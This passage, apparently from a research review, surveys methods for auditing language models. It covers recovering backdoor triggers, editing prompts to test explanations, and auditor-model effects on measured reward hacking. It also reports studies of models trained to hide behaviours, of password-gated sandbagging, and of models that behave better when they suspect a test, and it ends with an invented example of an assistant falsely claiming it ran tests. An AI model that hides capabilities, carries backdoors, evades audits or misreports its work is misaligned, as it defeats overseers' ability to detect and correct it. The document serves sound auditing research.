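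They also scanned six models that wrote insecure code when they saw a trigger. In four, the scanner recovered most or all of the planted phrase, and in one it found nothing. In the sixth, it found a phrase that looked nothing like the planted one but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Partial triggers often worked too. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted triggers could activate a backdoor. Having more phrases that work makes a backdoor easier to detect, but it also makes a working trigger weak evidence of the exact phrase someone used.

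The scanner relies on the trigger appearing in the model's outputs, which rarely happens with some models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive writing about Harry Potter, regardless of the exact wording. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built the largest of these tests, with about 800 backdoored models and matching clean ones. Three gradient-based searches never recovered a planted trigger and found only general jailbreaks, which work without the backdoor. A much simpler method, which tried candidates one at a time and ranked them by success rate, picked out the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. But Hughes and colleagues had put the trigger on the list of about 24,000 candidates. An auditor could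 try every one-token trigger, but a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token phrases, which is too many to try.

A jailbreak found in a suspect model isn't evidence of tampering if a clean model has jailbreaks that work equally well. Hughes and colleagues report that some backdoored models had become broadly easier to jailbreak, and they treat this as a useful warning sign even when nobody recovers the trigger. It doesn't prove tampering, because poor safety training could have the same effect, and few auditors have a clean copy of the model for comparison.

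### Testing an explanation by editing the prompt

If an auditor has correctly identified the cause of a behaviour, removing that cause should change the behaviour. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a program that looks for odd responses to real users' prompts, then edits the prompts to find their causes.

Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to, but not including, the first value, and then adds the second. With the values 10 and 2 it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but in 26 of 30 responses Gemma gave the wrong range, typically 2 to 9. With the parameters renamed "a" and "b", only one of 30 responses was wrong. The names "upper" and "lower" also caused the mistake, while "multiplier" and "offset" didn't. This is good evidence that Gemma was relying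 on the names and not on the arithmetic, but it doesn't show which computation inside Gemma goes wrong.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether tools that read activations would help a second model predict the results of such edits. The second model saw the original exchange and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. None of the three tools, including sparse autoencoders, improved its predictions, although all three had helped in earlier audits of models with planted behaviours. The tools usually detected both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. When an edit did change the behaviour, one tool's descriptions included the causal link only 0.6% of the time. The experiment excluded steering and patching, because a model that could intervene could have run the test it was supposed to predict.

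*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) treats the name of an internal feature as a hypothesis to be checked against new examples, edited prompts and changes to the feature itself. Wu and Che trained two models to promote odd causes, such as a fictional dessert brand. Intervening on the features their method found reduced the promotion to zero in all six combinations of model and cause, and promotion stayed at zero on matched harmless controls. The reduction is strong evidence that the features affect the promotion. The control result adds less, because promotion there started at zero and could not fall, so it can't show whether the intervention also suppresses other things.

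### How the auditor affects the rate

Many audits now use one model to write test scenarios for another, and the measured rate of bad behaviour can depend heavily on what the first model has read. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Petri, a program in which an auditor model invents a situation and plays everyone and everything in it except the target. Judges then score the target's behaviour from 1 to 10.

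The clearest results were for reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. For one auditor-target pair, the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor could read records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark. For another pair, it fell from 4.8 to 1.3 when the auditor could use a real codebase for inspiration. The target model was the same within each comparison.

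The records seem to have mattered less than the description that came with them. Giving the auditor only the abstract of the benchmark paper produced most of the increase, so the auditor had probably learned more about how to set up the situation than about the target. The increase also disappeared when Slater and colleagues framed the behaviour differently. Neither kind of material consistently affected the other two behaviours, going along with harmful instructions and giving in to a user's bad ideas.

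An auditor who tries several set-ups and reports the highest score could therefore report 6.1 for a model that scores 1.7 under another reasonable set-up. Choosing the set-up in advance would prevent this. The scores are also uncertain because the judges agreed only moderately (0.63 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement).

### How often auditors find what is there

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to measure how often an audit succeeds when there is a hidden behaviour to find. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattering users and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and taught each in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing a model that behaves this way. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, and the harsher method also penalised confessions.

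Claude Haiku 4.5 was the auditor. It could always chat with the target and usually had one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The table shows some of the success rates across all 56 models.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the target continue plain text | 34.5–35.0% |
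| The same, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the target's reply begins, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations produced by Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need access only to the target's inputs and outputs. They did well partly because the helper did work the auditor tended to neglect. When the auditor had to run plain-text continuation itself, it never tried the technique in two thirds of its investigations. These tools also suit models that learned their behaviour from documents, because such models may simply reproduce what was in the documents. One target gave only praise to researchers from Anthropic. When it had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked there, and the auditor then compared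 how it treated people from different companies.

Tools that read or change activations sometimes helped. In one set of models that were sceptical of AI regulation, the auditor found the behaviour in one of 16 investigations with ordinary chat and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, but in 15 with each of two tools that had a helper. The auditor often failed to use good evidence. For example, a sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

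Auditors' success depended heavily on how the target had been trained. Averaged over the tools, they succeeded in 51.3% of investigations when the target had learned from documents and received the milder training against confessing, but in only 22.2% when it had learned from conversations and received the harsher training. On these harder targets, nine of the 12 tools lowered the success rate, and none raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor who had tested a tool only on the easier targets would trust it far too much.

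A failed search is stronger evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour if the search is good at finding such behaviours. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour of this kind. If the search would find it 58% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 10%. If the search would find it only 22% of the time, the probability falls to about 16%. Real audits may be harder than this experiment, in which Haiku was told that there was something to find and had ten guesses. Every target had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment couldn't measure how often Haiku would report one in a model that had none.

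More searching helps. In 2025, Anthropic reported that an investigator agent uncovered one model's hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings. The researchers had used the same model while developing the agent, so these rates may be too high.

### Models built to fool the auditor

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a deliberately difficult audit for *sandbagging*, which means hiding a capability by doing badly on a test. One team trained two models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password, and three harmless models with distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers without training any of the models. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models.

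With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the second team got two of five right. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored both sandbaggers to full performance. But it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. Limited-parameter finetuning needs control models for the same reason. This ambiguity matters less to a developer who only wants an accurate score, and Taylor and colleagues recommend such training to remove possible sandbagging. They warn that a password is a simple substitute for real sandbagging, and that a model with its own reasons to underperform might be harder to correct.

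Probes, which read activations for signs of deception, correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the distracting habits also triggered them. A developer who knows which tool an auditor will use can prepare for it, as Geirhos and colleagues did when they made a classifier's visualizations show whatever they chose. An auditor can make this harder by keeping some tests secret and combining tools that depend on different things. If a prompt search, a finetuning test and records of real use all fail to reveal a behaviour, the developer would have had to fool all three to hide it.

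### Models that suspect a test

A model may also mislead an audit without having been altered to do so, if it recognises a test and behaves better than usual. Taylor and colleagues point out that leading models can already behave differently during evaluations. This most undermines claims that a model lacks a behaviour. The problem is worse for optimized prompts because strange or contrived requests are more likely to look like tests.

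Researchers originally gave auditors real code to make scenarios more realistic and so reduce the targets' suspicion that they were being tested. In the study by Slater and colleagues, the code raised the judges' realism ratings most in the two set-ups that had started lowest, from 6.8 to 8.3 and from 6.3 to 7.5. Reward hacking fell in both. If suspicion had been keeping the targets well behaved, more realism should have led to more reward hacking. But the code may also have limited the auditor's freedom to create tempting situations, so the two effects are hard to separate. The judges also barely agreed with one another about realism. They saw little sign that the targets knew they were being tested, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

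### One finding, from search result to claim

An invented example shows how the extra tests fit together. An auditor is examining a coding assistant in a setting where it can't run code. The auditor searches 2,000 prompts, with ten responses to each, for cases where the assistant says it has run the software's tests. The best prompt mentions that the software will be released in ten minutes, and the judge flags nine of the ten responses. The auditor suspects that deadlines cause false claims.

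The first step is to draw fresh samples. Of 200 new responses to the same prompt, the judge flags 90, and a person who reads those 90 confirms 80. The behaviour exists, but its rate for this prompt is about 40%, not 90%.

Next, the auditor writes 50 new coding requests, each in three versions, and samples four responses to each version. The assistant makes false claims in 24% of responses when the request mentions a deadline, 4% when it doesn't, and 5% when it contains an irrelevant sentence of the same length. So mentioning a deadline raises the rate of false claims, and the effect doesn't depend on the exact wording that the search selected. A control model, trained from the same base model on different data, makes false claims in 6% of responses with a deadline and 4% without, so not every similar model reacts this strongly to deadlines.

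To find out where the deadline has its effect, the auditor changes the assistant's internal state at one layer, on the last token of requests that don't mention a deadline. The table shows how much each change raises the log odds of a false claim.

| Change | Rise in log odds |
|---|---|
| Adding the deadline to the request itself | 2.0 |
| Copying the whole state from a run with the deadline | 1.2 |
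| Patching a direction trained to produce false claims | 3.0 |
| Patching a direction trained to match the whole-state effect | 1.2 |
| Moving the state equally far in a random direction (average of 100) | 0.1 |

The first trained direction affects the assistant more than the deadline does, so its effect can't measure how the assistant normally responds to a deadline. The auditor discards it and keeps the direction trained to match the whole state. The comparison with random directions shows that the kept direction's effect isn't just what any disturbance of that size would cause. But the auditor chose the size of the effect, and many other directions could produce the same effect.

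The auditor therefore has to test whether the direction predicts something it wasn't trained on. Before reading any records of real use, the auditor predicts that when a conversation mentions a deadline, false claims will be more common the further the assistant's state lies along the direction. The records contain 2,000 conversations from the same setting, of which 200 mention a deadline. The 100 of these that lie furthest along the direction contain 14 false claims, and the other 100 contain 4. The 1,800 that don't mention a deadline contain 36.

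The auditor can report that the assistant falsely claimed to have run tests in 2.7% of these conversations, that deadlines make such claims more likely, and that part of this effect probably works through one direction in the assistant's activations. The auditor can't report that the assistant would be honest if nobody mentioned a deadline, because two thirds of the false claims came from conversations that didn't mention one.
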